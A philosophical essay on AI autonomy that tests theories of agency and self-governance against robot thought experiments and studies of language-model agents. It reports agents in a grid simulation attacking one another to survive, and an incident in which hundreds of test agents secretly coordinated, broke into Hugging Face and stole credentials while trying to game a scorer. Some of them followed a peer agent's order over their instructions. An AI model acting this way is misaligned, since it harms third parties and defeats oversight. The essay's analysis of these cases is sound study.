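On the constitutive view, none of these tests can show that a language model is autonomous. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) assesses language models by three conditions that Barandiaran and others proposed for agency in general. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It makes its own parts and the membrane around them, so it has **individuality**. Some chemicals keep it going and others destroy it, so things can be good or bad for it, which gives it **norms** of its own. And it changes direction to reach more sugar, so it is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, a condition called **interactional asymmetry**.

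They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the last. Engineers produce and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't directly affect it, let alone keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed operations applied to that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The model has no norms of its own because nothing is at stake for it. It was trained to reduce a measure of error that other people had chosen, and when it makes a mistake, it typically carries on unless someone asks it to check.

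A model responds only when prompted, which counts against its being the source of its behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and that memory and planning tools increase its influence over what follows. They still conclude that a chatbot is an automaton for conversation, or a "library-that-talks".

The argument is strong for a model that has just left a conversation, because its internal settings haven't changed and it neither gains nor loses anything by leaving. The argument is less clear for the agents in Szeider's loop, whose notes changed as a result of what they did. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to act. If notes can restore Leonard's agency, they might also supply some of what a model without them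 lacks.

However, the notes in Szeider's study weren't precarious, because they stayed in the database whether or not the agent used them. The program also started the next cycle whatever the agent had written. A designer could come closer to meeting the constitutive conditions by making each memory fade unless the agent kept using it, as in Egbert and Barandiaran's habit model, and ending the loop if no memories remained. The agent would then have to keep up some pattern of activity to continue. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a network of self-sustaining habits can ground agency without a self-produced body, so their verdict on language models as engineers have built them doesn't extend to every system that might contain one.

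As with the cleaning robot, the constitutive verdict does little to test the 2007 conjecture. Under that verdict, a model lacks autonomy whether it leaves or stays, even if it has developed a firm preference through its own activity.

### The functional reply

A functionalist can reply that what matters is how a model's dispositions guide its choices, not what keeps the model in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the kind of view they reject with someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. On this view, the inference makes the behaviour intelligent, and a language model can make the same inference. Martela's argument that an agent such as Voyager has functional free will could support a similar reply.

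Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose grading a system's agency by how consistently it keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. None of these criteria requires the system to maintain itself. The proposal is untested and is meant to help regulators limit what agents do, but it suggests what a functionalist might measure.

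The task-preference results give this reply some support. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and many models show such dispositions. It would be odd to deny that a model prefers creative work in this sense merely because it doesn't repair its own hardware. A person on life support still has preferences, even though other people and equipment keep her alive.

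But autonomy requires more than stable dispositions. Boddy and Joseph suggest building sliders that would let an operator adjust an agent's internal activity to make its preferences more or less rigid. Suppose an operator turned the slider up until a model avoided tedious work however anyone phrased the request. The model's preference would then be stable and would reliably guide its choices, but the model would be no more autonomous than before. It would only be harder for users to influence, and the operator could still reverse the change with the slider.

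## Language-model agents that departed from their assignments

The models that picked a pastime or left a conversation had permission, but other agents have departed from their assignments without being offered the choice. In a 2025 simulation, agents told to fetch treasure often avoided it when the route was deadly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. Either case could look like an agent putting its own goal ahead of somebody else's, but other causes can produce the same behaviour.

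### Treasure beyond the poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used language models to control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, and dies when its energy runs out. At each step, the model receives a list of what is nearby, the agent's energy level and its notes from the last three steps. It replies with its thoughts and an action. The instructions do not tell it to survive.

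For the treasure experiment, the researchers added the task of going north to collect the treasure within 20 steps. The way was safe in one version, but in the other the agent had to cross a poison area, and they warned it in the prompt that it would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison. They also counted hesitation, meaning sideways moves and other actions near the poison that didn't take the agent north.

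| Model | Compliance on safe ground | Compliance with poison | Average hesitation with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33.3% | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33.3% | 11.3 |

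The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. A fall from six successes to two would be weak evidence about any single model, but three models showed the same fall, so the poison almost certainly made a difference. GPT-4o mini's results add little evidence, because it failed half the time even without poison. Masumori and Ikegami point out that larger models kept going despite the danger, though GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o mini.

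It isn't clear what the compliant agents achieved. GPT-4.1's compliance was 100 per cent with and without poison, but it advanced 14 squares on average when the ground was safe and only 6.7 when there was poison. The poison may have killed its agents on the way. If so, they followed the instruction by walking into the poison but didn't complete the task.

If so, an agent had a reason to hold back whether or not it valued its life, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. GPT-4o might have made its many sideways moves to look for a way round the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku made hardly any such moves, so its failures may have had a different cause.

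Masumori and Ikegami favour another explanation. When people write about decisions, their reasoning reflects a concern for survival, and a model that learns to predict their writing picks up the same reasoning. The researchers leave open whether the result is "genuine goal formation" or "sophisticated pattern matching".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had assigned its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet.

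METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

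An early report by Fortune (2026) said that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later found that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their method. They hoped to find information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

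The investigators used AI agents to label the motives that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
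| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were therefore searching for answers, but that was rarely their only motive. METR cautions that nobody inspected these labels in detail. Its AI analysts made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records they read.

The check that the agents were trying to defeat did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

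At least some of the agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but added, "Yet goal solution." Others read the messages and refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

Whether the attackers departed from their assigned task depends on who or what assigned it. They broke their instructions, but training also sets an agent tasks, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code. A student who breaks into the examiner's office to read the marking scheme breaks the rules of the exam but still wants a good mark. Similarly, the agents showed a great deal of autonomy in how they pursued their goal, but for most of them the goal was still to pass the test.

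### Four causes and how to tell them apart

One way to classify such cases is by motive. *The Shadow Self* (2026) lists motives for risky actions by language-model agents, including power seeking, saving effort and resisting shutdown. But the same motive can have different sources. An agent might resist shutdown because it couldn't finish its work if switched off, or because training has given it a goal of self-preservation. Judging the 2007 conjecture requires knowing what caused the agent to depart from its assignment, which an experimenter can find out by changing one thing at a time.

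| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of an assigned goal or trained-in reward by forbidden means | Remove the score, or make the task possible by permitted means | The departure stops |
| Imitation of human text | Tell a different story but keep the consequences the same | The departure changes with the story |
| Error | Correct the agent's information, or remove the obstacle it misjudged | The agent returns to its task |
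| Self-generated preference | Give copies of the agent different histories, then put them in the same situation | The copies behave differently, and the departure survives the other three changes |

**Forbidden methods** can be harmless. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards, mentions agents that run a search because the procedure requires it and then guess the answer anyway. Such an agent would presumably skip the search if nobody checked for it.

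This is also the best-supported explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and according to OpenAI, these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The vast majority of agents that left their assignments had little hope of succeeding by permitted means. One of the main organisers also seemed to drop the attack after other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the software they had to break into. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

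The obvious experiment would be to run the agents again without a score, or with an accurate description of the scorer. METR couldn't do this with the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Even that experiment might not be decisive. An agent rewarded in training for probing its surroundings on thousands of tasks may keep probing when it isn't being scored. This would show that it wasn't calculating how to raise its score on this occasion, but the behaviour could still be a habit from training. Comparing copies with different histories since training would help, because such a habit should be present in every copy from the start.

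**Imitation** is harder to test, because what a model has learned from human writing affects its behaviour in every situation. Another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments comes close to testing it. They put two agents next to each other with little energy and no food, and let them share energy or kill each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence to tell it that it was a player in a simulation game, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without that sentence.

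They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly disappeared when the situation was presented as a game. But imitation would also predict a change, since the story was different even though the rules about energy and death were the same. Repeating the treasure experiment with a prompt that said the agent's run would end, rather than that it would die, would be useful.

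*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested whether the prompt itself was suggesting bad behaviour to models under threat. When the researchers removed risky actions from the list of choices, or removed the list altogether, the models still behaved riskily at a comparably high rate. This rules out the explanation that they chose risky actions simply because the prompt listed them, but they could still have been following patterns from human text.

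A preference that began in imitation or training can still be the agent's own. But nothing in the treasure experiment suggests that the agent's own activity produced its preference. Each agent had at most 20 steps and kept notes on only the last three, so its caution about poison was very probably in the model before the agent took its first step.

Error explains some of what happened in both cases. GPT-4o mini's failures on safe ground can't have come from avoiding poison, and they make its failures near the poison hard to interpret. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' false belief about the scorer explains why they put so much effort into studying the scorer, but not why they were willing to cheat. If somebody had corrected the belief, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but many would presumably have submitted flags obtained by a forbidden route.

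The strongest candidates for a self-generated preference are the agents that put the group's work ahead of their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing but might give the others information about the scorer. One reasoned that its run would end before it could see the result, and that taking part would be altruistic. A wish to maximise its own score can't explain this. The goal also arose during the run, since an agent had no group to help until it found the messages.

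There are good reasons for doubt, however. Many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to give up. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated until others pressed it, then reasoned that its own prospects might be "already near zero". The agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication began with training in which agents were supposed to work together, so the tendency to cooperate may have come from that training.

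Some agents easily adopted other agents' goals. One stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had authorisation. On Castelfranchi's account, an autonomous agent can adopt somebody else's goal, but only through its own beliefs and decision. This agent did decide to continue, but it treated a peer's order as permission that the peer had no power to give.

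An experimenter could test whether an agent had formed a lasting preference for helping the group by giving it a new task that it could complete honestly. The agent would keep its notes and access to the messages, but helping would no longer affect anyone's score. If it still left its work to help, and a copy that had never seen the messages did not, that would be evidence that the agent had formed the preference through its own history. Such a preference would also have to persist through some changes in setting. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This suggests the tendency is fragile, although the result doesn't identify its cause.

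The agents that kept to their task are no easier to classify. GPT-4.1 walked into the poison every time, but it may have given little weight to dying, judged the task worth the risk, or simply followed the instruction. A firefighter who enters a burning house isn't less autonomous than one who turns back, which is a reason for caution about ranking GPT-4o as more autonomous than GPT-4.1.

### Whom people hold responsible

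Anyone who heard only that 700 agents had attacked a company would probably say the agents did it, whatever their reason. Carro and Lagnado's stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts help show what such a judgement depends on. People saw the AI as more of a cause when it had chosen the means, but choosing the goal as well did not increase this further.

The researchers recruited English-speaking participants online in Britain and the United States, and gave each version of the story to between 52 and 56 people. Participants rated the human user as well as the AI, on scales from 0 to 100:

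| What the AI decided | User as cause | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user set the goal and the means | 82.0 | 47.4 |
| The means | 50.9 | 73.7 |
| The goal and the means | 48.0 | 73.2 |

Blame followed the same pattern as causation, even though the AI in the last story was the most autonomous by Carro and Lagnado's definition, which includes generating one's own goals. They take this idea from Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe.

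Ideas about autonomy did seem to influence the ratings in another way. In a further experiment with 160 participants, the researchers swapped the roles, so an AI gave the orders and a human carried them out. When the order specified hacking, participants rated the human who obeyed it at about 84 for causation, compared with 62 for an AI that obeyed the same order from a human. The researchers suggest that people see a human as free to refuse. An AI that only follows orders may look more like a tool.

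Another version divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out under the model's step-by-step direction. The user had asked only for money. Participants gave the tool a higher rating for causation (78.4) than the language model (68.7). If causal ratings tracked autonomy, one would expect the language model to be rated higher. Participants may have given more weight to which component acted last before the harm.

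An AI doesn't necessarily seem like less of a source when someone else contributes, either. When the researchers added a developer who had neglected or ignored safety tests, participants rated the developer as an important cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. All these results come from variations on one fictional crime, so they may not apply to other acts.

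The attack on Hugging Face most resembles the story in which a user sets the goal and the AI chooses illegal means. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments would probably have rated the agents as a major cause, and rightly, since the agents did break in and no human had told them to. But something can cause an act without being autonomous. If the cleaning robot knocks over the newspaper stand because its wheel sensor has drifted, the robot has caused the damage even though it had no preference for doing so.

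## An agent designed to want its task

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left their assignments, and so did the cleaning robot that took to visiting the station doors. Suppose the robot's manufacturer releases a new model about as intelligent as a human. It can plan, hold a conversation and think about its own wishes, and its designers have given it a strong desire to keep floors clean. It is free to leave the station but has never wanted to. A second, equally intelligent robot works beside it but leaves its route most afternoons to watch people at the glass doors. If leaving a task makes an agent more autonomous, the second robot should be more autonomous than the first.

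Philosophers have developed theories of personal autonomy to answer similar questions about people. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explain that these theories typically set two kinds of condition. Authenticity conditions require a person to act on values and desires that are her own, not the result of manipulation, oppression or undue influence. Competency conditions require skills and attitudes such as self-respect and the ability to reflect critically on one's values. Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems meet neither kind of condition. Both imagined robots can reflect, so the main question in comparing them is what makes a desire an agent's own.

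### Endorsing one's own desires

One answer is that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. Harry Frankfurt proposed a theory of this kind in 1971, originally as an account of free will. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette.

His best-known example is the unwilling addict. Such an addict might be a hospital porter who slips away during a shift to buy heroin. He wants the drug, but he also wants to stay at work, and he hopes the desire to stay will be stronger. When it isn't, he feels overpowered. He has left his assigned task because of a strong and lasting desire, but few people would call his departure autonomous.

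Suppose a woman has promised to drive her elderly neighbour to the hospital every Thursday. One hot Thursday her friends invite her to the beach, and she would much rather go. She drives her neighbour anyway, because she wants her promises to matter more to her than a day at the beach. She is acting autonomously, even though the task is dull and arises from someone else's needs.

On this theory, the second robot's visits to the doors count towards its autonomy only if it approves of its desire to make them. If it finds the visits a nuisance and keeps trying to stop, it is like the porter. The first robot has no wish to be rid of its love of clean floors, so it seems to be as autonomous as the woman who keeps her promise.

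Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Luck and d'Inverno's tyre-fitting robot is one. It turns towards the charger when its hunger is strong enough, and neither approves of this nor regrets it.

The theory's weakness is that designers can supply the second-order desire along with the first. A manufacturer that wanted a dependable robot would surely make it pleased with its love of clean floors. If the robot also endorses being pleased, the designers could have supplied that endorsement too. Formosa and colleagues report the human version of this objection, in which people raised under oppression sincerely endorse the values it taught them.

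Gerald Dworkin dealt with the problem in 1976 by adding a condition of procedural independence. A person must identify with her desires, and she must not have come to identify with them through manipulation or deception. That seems right, but the condition still needs an account of which influences are manipulative.

### Giving oneself a law

Kant's theory avoids the regress because it doesn't rely on a further desire. For Kant, a will is autonomous because it can give itself a law, by acting on principles it could will everybody to follow. A will that follows a desire or somebody else's authority is heteronomous, wherever the desire came from. A robot that cleans only because it loves cleaning and one that wanders off only because it loves crowds are both following an inclination.

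The woman who keeps her promise does better. Kant argued that nobody could will a world in which everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, because promises would then be worthless. If she drives to the hospital for that sort of reason, she is obeying a law she gives herself, even though her neighbour benefits.

A Kantian agent would leave its task when the task was wrong. If the station caught fire and people fleeing could slip on a wet corridor floor, a robot that stopped mopping on principle would be exercising its autonomy. On an ordinary day, the same robot might exercise it by finishing a round it had agreed to do. A Kantian could also see more autonomy in the OpenAI agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face than in those that took part, even though refusing kept it within its instructions. This would depend on whether the agent refused because it understood what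 was wrong with the attack or because training had made refusal likely.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* defends a sense of autonomy in which an autonomous machine is necessarily ethical. This is far from how most people use the word, since a thief who has thought hard about his life and decided to keep stealing seems to be governing himself. Kantians can reply that he has the capacity for autonomy but is failing to exercise it.

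Their theory is less useful when morality permits either choice. Cleaning floors and watching crowds are both permissible, so we can't use Kant's test to determine whether either robot's preference is its own.

### How a desire came about

In a third group of theories, autonomy depends on how a person acquired her desires. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells an example from Alfred Mele (1995). Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but is thriving in her own way, until the dean of her department has her hypnotised into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Both women now work all day and are glad to. Intuitively, Ann is autonomous and the dean has severely damaged Beth's autonomy. Neither woman leaves her work, so leaving can't explain the difference in their autonomy.

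John Christman suggested in 1991 that we ask whether a person would have resisted acquiring a desire if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it. Beth would presumably have resisted the dean. The first robot is a harder case, because no earlier robot with other wishes existed to object. If its designers explained how they had made it love clean floors, it might well be delighted. Christman also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, which is hard to establish for a robot whose designers chose the standards by which it judges its own history.

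Mele's own theory depends on the difference between causing a desire and compelling it. As Bales reads him, designers compel a desire if they implant it so deeply that the agent lacks the psychological resources to weaken it and so can't in practice shed it. People may be born with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they also have a rich mental life with many desires they can give up. If the first robot cares only about floors, it has no other desire that could lead it to change.

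Being unable to give up a desire isn't always a defect. A father may be unable to stop loving his daughter, and we wouldn't usually think him less autonomous for it. Mele's theory can count him as autonomous because he developed his love after birth, through his own capacities for controlling his mental life.

The second robot isn't automatically more autonomous than the first. If its designers gave it an unsheddable desire to watch crowds, they have compelled it too. Bales notes that, on Mele's account, an implanted desire that the agent can't shed counts against autonomy even if it has nothing to do with serving anyone. If an engineer built a robot that couldn't help wandering off, its departures would resemble the porter's, except that the robot might not mind them.

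### A life planned before birth

Historical theories must identify a difference between the designed robot and an ordinary person, whose genes and upbringing also shaped her before she could consent. Mele's zygote argument, from his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, challenges that difference. It concerns a deterministic universe, in which the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

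A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She works out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, would grow into somebody who brings it about, and she assembles that zygote atom by atom. It becomes Ernie. Nobody hypnotises or threatens him, and he grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later, after careful deliberation, he does exactly what Diana planned. The argument then runs:

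1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of an ordinary human being in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

Mele presents this argument as a challenge to compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even if determinism is true, but doesn't commit himself to its conclusion. Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Compatibilists have to reject one of the premises.

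John Martin Fischer rejects the first. The same zygote could have come from an ordinary couple who had no plans for it, and Ernie would then have lived the same life and deliberated the same way. Fischer doesn't see how an intention somebody had thirty years earlier could make Ernie any less responsible.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias reject the second. They look for the cause on which an action depends most reliably across different circumstances. For an ordinary person, that cause is usually her own deliberation, but for Ernie it is Diana's intention, because Diana would have chosen another zygote to get the same result if conditions had been different.

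The second premise is the one that matters for comparing two agents. If it is true, Ernie is as free as his neighbours, even if none of them is free, so Diana's planning doesn't make him less free than they are. If the same holds for autonomy, the first robot isn't less autonomous merely because somebody designed it. But Diana planned only one action, and Ernie has many desires that he can examine and abandon, while the robot has one overriding desire that it can't abandon.

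The story also shows that leaving an assigned task may reveal little about an agent's autonomy. Suppose Diana had wanted Ernie to resign from a bank on his thirtieth birthday. He surprises his employer and resigns for reasons he has thought through, but he also carries out Diana's plan in every detail. A manufacturer could likewise design the second robot to desert the station in its third year.

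Puzzles like this lead Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, to object to using the word "autonomy" for machines. He argues that the moral sense of the word brings in the debate about free will, which may be impossible to settle even for humans. He thinks the engineering sense, which is independence from human control, misdescribes how people actually develop such systems. His first worry is reasonable if the aim is to show that a machine is fully autonomous. It matters less when comparing degrees of autonomy, because Ann seems more autonomous than Beth whether or not the universe is deterministic.

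### Servants who enjoy their work

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, defends building robots much like the first one. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make a person to almost any specification. Suppose that in the distant future natural selection has produced human beings with a strong inborn passion for art or science. Nobody would say that they had less autonomy than we do. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, because autonomy would then depend on how a person came into existence even when the result is exactly the same.

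Petersen then argues that if a person born with a passion for sculpture can act freely, so can one born with an equally strong passion for laundry. He denies that we would be using the laundry-lover merely as a means, which Kant forbids, because it would be pursuing its own ends as well as ours.

Petersen also requires that such a person be able to reflect on its desires and perhaps reason itself out of them, as Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on hunger. If the laundry-lover did so, it would be wrong to make it keep doing laundry. But Petersen thinks it might be about as unlikely to do so as we are to reason ourselves out of eating.

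Bales disagrees, even about a case he makes as favourable to servitude as he can. His imagined servants are happy, never do anything immoral, are free to leave, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He does not object to design itself, since he doubts that he would be any less autonomous if a god had designed him. But he argues that making an agent to be a servant impairs its autonomy, for two reasons.

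The first concerns what the servant wants. The servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and cooks because a human wants to eat, so all its aims derive from somebody else's. Bales compares it to a wife, described by Thomas Hill, who wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She seems to lack self-respect, which Bales thinks autonomy requires. But she still has some wishes of her own, and the servant has none.

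His second reason concerns how the servant came to want these things. He holds that autonomy depends partly on an agent's relations with others. Designers who shape a person's will to serve their own wishes treat that person as a tool, and this lack of respect makes their influence illegitimate, unlike that of physical laws or ordinary parents.

The first of these reasons applies better to some servants than to others. Suppose the station staff decide they like dusty floors. A robot that wants to please the staff will stop mopping at once, while one that loves clean floors will be dismayed. The second robot's desire benefits the staff but doesn't depend on what they want, so it isn't derivative in the way the wife's desires are.

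Bales says that much of his argument also covers robots of this second type, but his reply to another of Petersen's examples suggests a limit. Breeders have shaped labradors to enjoy fetching, and nobody thinks this wrongs the dogs. Bales answers that labradors have many other desires and often want to fetch more than people want them to. A robot that wants to keep mopping when the staff want to lock up also wants to do its task more than people want it to, so it falls short of the dog only because it has no other desires.

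Bales accepts that an AI could serve people to some extent without losing autonomy if it had a wider range of desires and could give up many of them. Such an agent would sometimes have its own reasons to leave its work, but it could be autonomous without ever acting on them. A servant whose desires all derived from its owner's would be no more autonomous if it failed to do an errand because it got lost.

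Petersen also argues that creating such a servant leaves nobody worse off. The laundry-lover couldn't have existed without its love of laundry, so making it that way can't have harmed it. Bales replies that an act can wrong somebody without leaving her worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room may wrong her, even if the meal does her no harm. This part of the dispute is about whether creating the servant is permissible, and Petersen could be right about that even if the servant lacked autonomy.

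### Room to change one's mind

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes two space probes that have the same values but different histories. Sun Probe is conscious and intelligent. As soon as it wakes, it sets off on a three-day scientific mission that will end with its destruction in the Sun. It knows that its designers gave it this ambition, and it joyfully approves. Second Probe starts with childish values, grows up with robot parents and goes to a robot school. It encounters other ways of life and eventually becomes a solar scientist. By the time it sets off for the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe except in its memories.

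Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it has had the chance to weigh its values against others over a long period. Both probes complete the mission, so the difference in autonomy again doesn't depend on abandoning it. They propose a Value-Openness Design Policy, under which an AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have enough time and opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

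Petersen could answer with another duplicate, a copy of Second Probe that the Person-o-Matic makes at launch, memories included. The copy would seem to remember a childhood it never had, and it would reason about the mission exactly as the original did. Schwitzgebel and Garza would presumably have to call it less autonomous than the original, which is uncomfortable. But anyone who thinks that history doesn't matter must say that Beth is as autonomous as Ann, and that is uncomfortable too.

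A designer might also follow the policy while leaving little to chance. Somebody with Diana's foresight could give each robot child a temperament that would lead it to solar science no matter what it encountered at school. The children would explore freely, and all of them would volunteer for the Sun.

Comparing copies of the cleaning robot with different histories would help here too. One copy could spend a few years in a library, another in a garden and a third in a concert hall before the station offered them the job. If every copy came back whatever it had experienced, the years away might have had no real effect on the choice. If some stayed away, and those that returned could explain what they were giving up, the returning copies' love of clean floors would come partly from their own histories.

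Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, considers the finished agent rather than its history. He argues that an AI with the moral standing of a person should have enough self-respect to put its own interests first when they warrant it, and to rebel if people oppress it badly enough. He concludes that designers should not make it perfectly obedient, even if obedience would make it happy. He takes the risks of uncontrolled AI seriously and accepts that his position conflicts with common ways of reducing them.

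Schwitzgebel contrasts such a servant with a man who washes dishes for a living because the job suits him. The man follows his employer's reasonable requests but doesn't regard his own interests as secondary. The two might do the same work in the same way until the employer asked for something outrageous. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, people create an AI with a human-like mind that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. The dishwasher would refuse such a request, while the servant would be glad to help.

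Of the philosophical views considered here, this view best supports the 2007 conjecture, if self-respect is part of autonomy, as Bales believes. An agent with self-respect must be prepared to abandon its task for its own sake in some circumstances. But it only needs to be ready to leave, and those circumstances may never arise. Leaving a decent job on a whim doesn't take more self-respect than keeping it.

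### Human goals and human authority

All these theories allow that a designed agent might have desires of its own. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is more sceptical. She accepts that AI systems can behave autonomously, including by identifying and pursuing goals. But she argues that their higher-level goals come from their designers, and that any goals a system sets itself are sub-goals that serve these.

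Popa's example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, and when the evidence is unclear it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. That decision makes sense only given its designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help. Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. If the program fails a patient, she wants us to look at the designers, and perhaps at the doctors who thought it suitable for the case, instead of blaming the software.

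On Popa's view, both cleaning robots ultimately serve human goals. The second robot's visits to the doors are a sub-goal if they help achieve something its designers wanted. Otherwise they may be a design fault, but they don't give the robot an independent end. This is a good argument for holding designers responsible, but as a general limit on autonomy it would also count against the autonomy of the farmer's daughter whose father raised her to love the land. Popa says that animals' goals, unlike those of machines, come from nature and upbringing. But Second Probe had an upbringing too, and Popa would need to explain why it doesn't count.

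Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, regardless of where their goals came from. A mandate authorises an agent to do certain things on a person's behalf, and that person can revoke it. An agent under a mandate is delegated, and an agent without one is autonomous, even if all its goals came from somebody else. Ferreira counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, and a coding assistant that completes a task for a developer as delegated.

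The first robot could therefore become autonomous without changing. If the station's managers gave up their authority over it but let it stay, it would be autonomous in Ferreira's sense even though it went on mopping the same floors for the same reasons. The second robot doesn't become autonomous by walking off to the doors, because the managers still have authority over it. It is a delegated agent that has neglected its work. Even an agent that had formed a new goal entirely through its own experience would remain delegated as long as somebody kept that authority over it.

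Ferreira separates authority from ownership. An autonomous agent still has an owner who keeps it running and can shut it down, which he thinks accountability requires. Some political philosophers would say that such an agent isn't free. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) describes the neo-republican view, on which the servant of a kind master remains unfree because the master could interfere at any time. A robot whose owner has never used the off-switch is in a similar position, since it may follow nobody's instructions but still depends on its owner's goodwill.

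Ferreira's definition is useful for deciding who should answer for an agent's conduct, but we can't use it to tell whether the agent's desires are its own. If the hospital dismissed the porter, he would no longer have a task to leave, but he would still be addicted, and so no more autonomous in Frankfurt's sense.

### Autonomy and moral status

Bales and Schwitzgebel both discuss machines that matter morally for their own sake. Philosophers call this moral patiency and distinguish it from moral agency, the capacity to act on moral requirements and bear responsibility for doing so. Whether an agent's autonomy affects what we owe it depends on what moral patiency requires.

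Formosa and colleagues hold that it requires consciousness. They also think a future machine might have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. Such a machine would have moral duties, but nobody would owe it anything for its own sake. By this reasoning, a robot that stopped mopping during a fire because it understood the danger to passengers might deserve some credit for its judgement without having any interests for us to consider.

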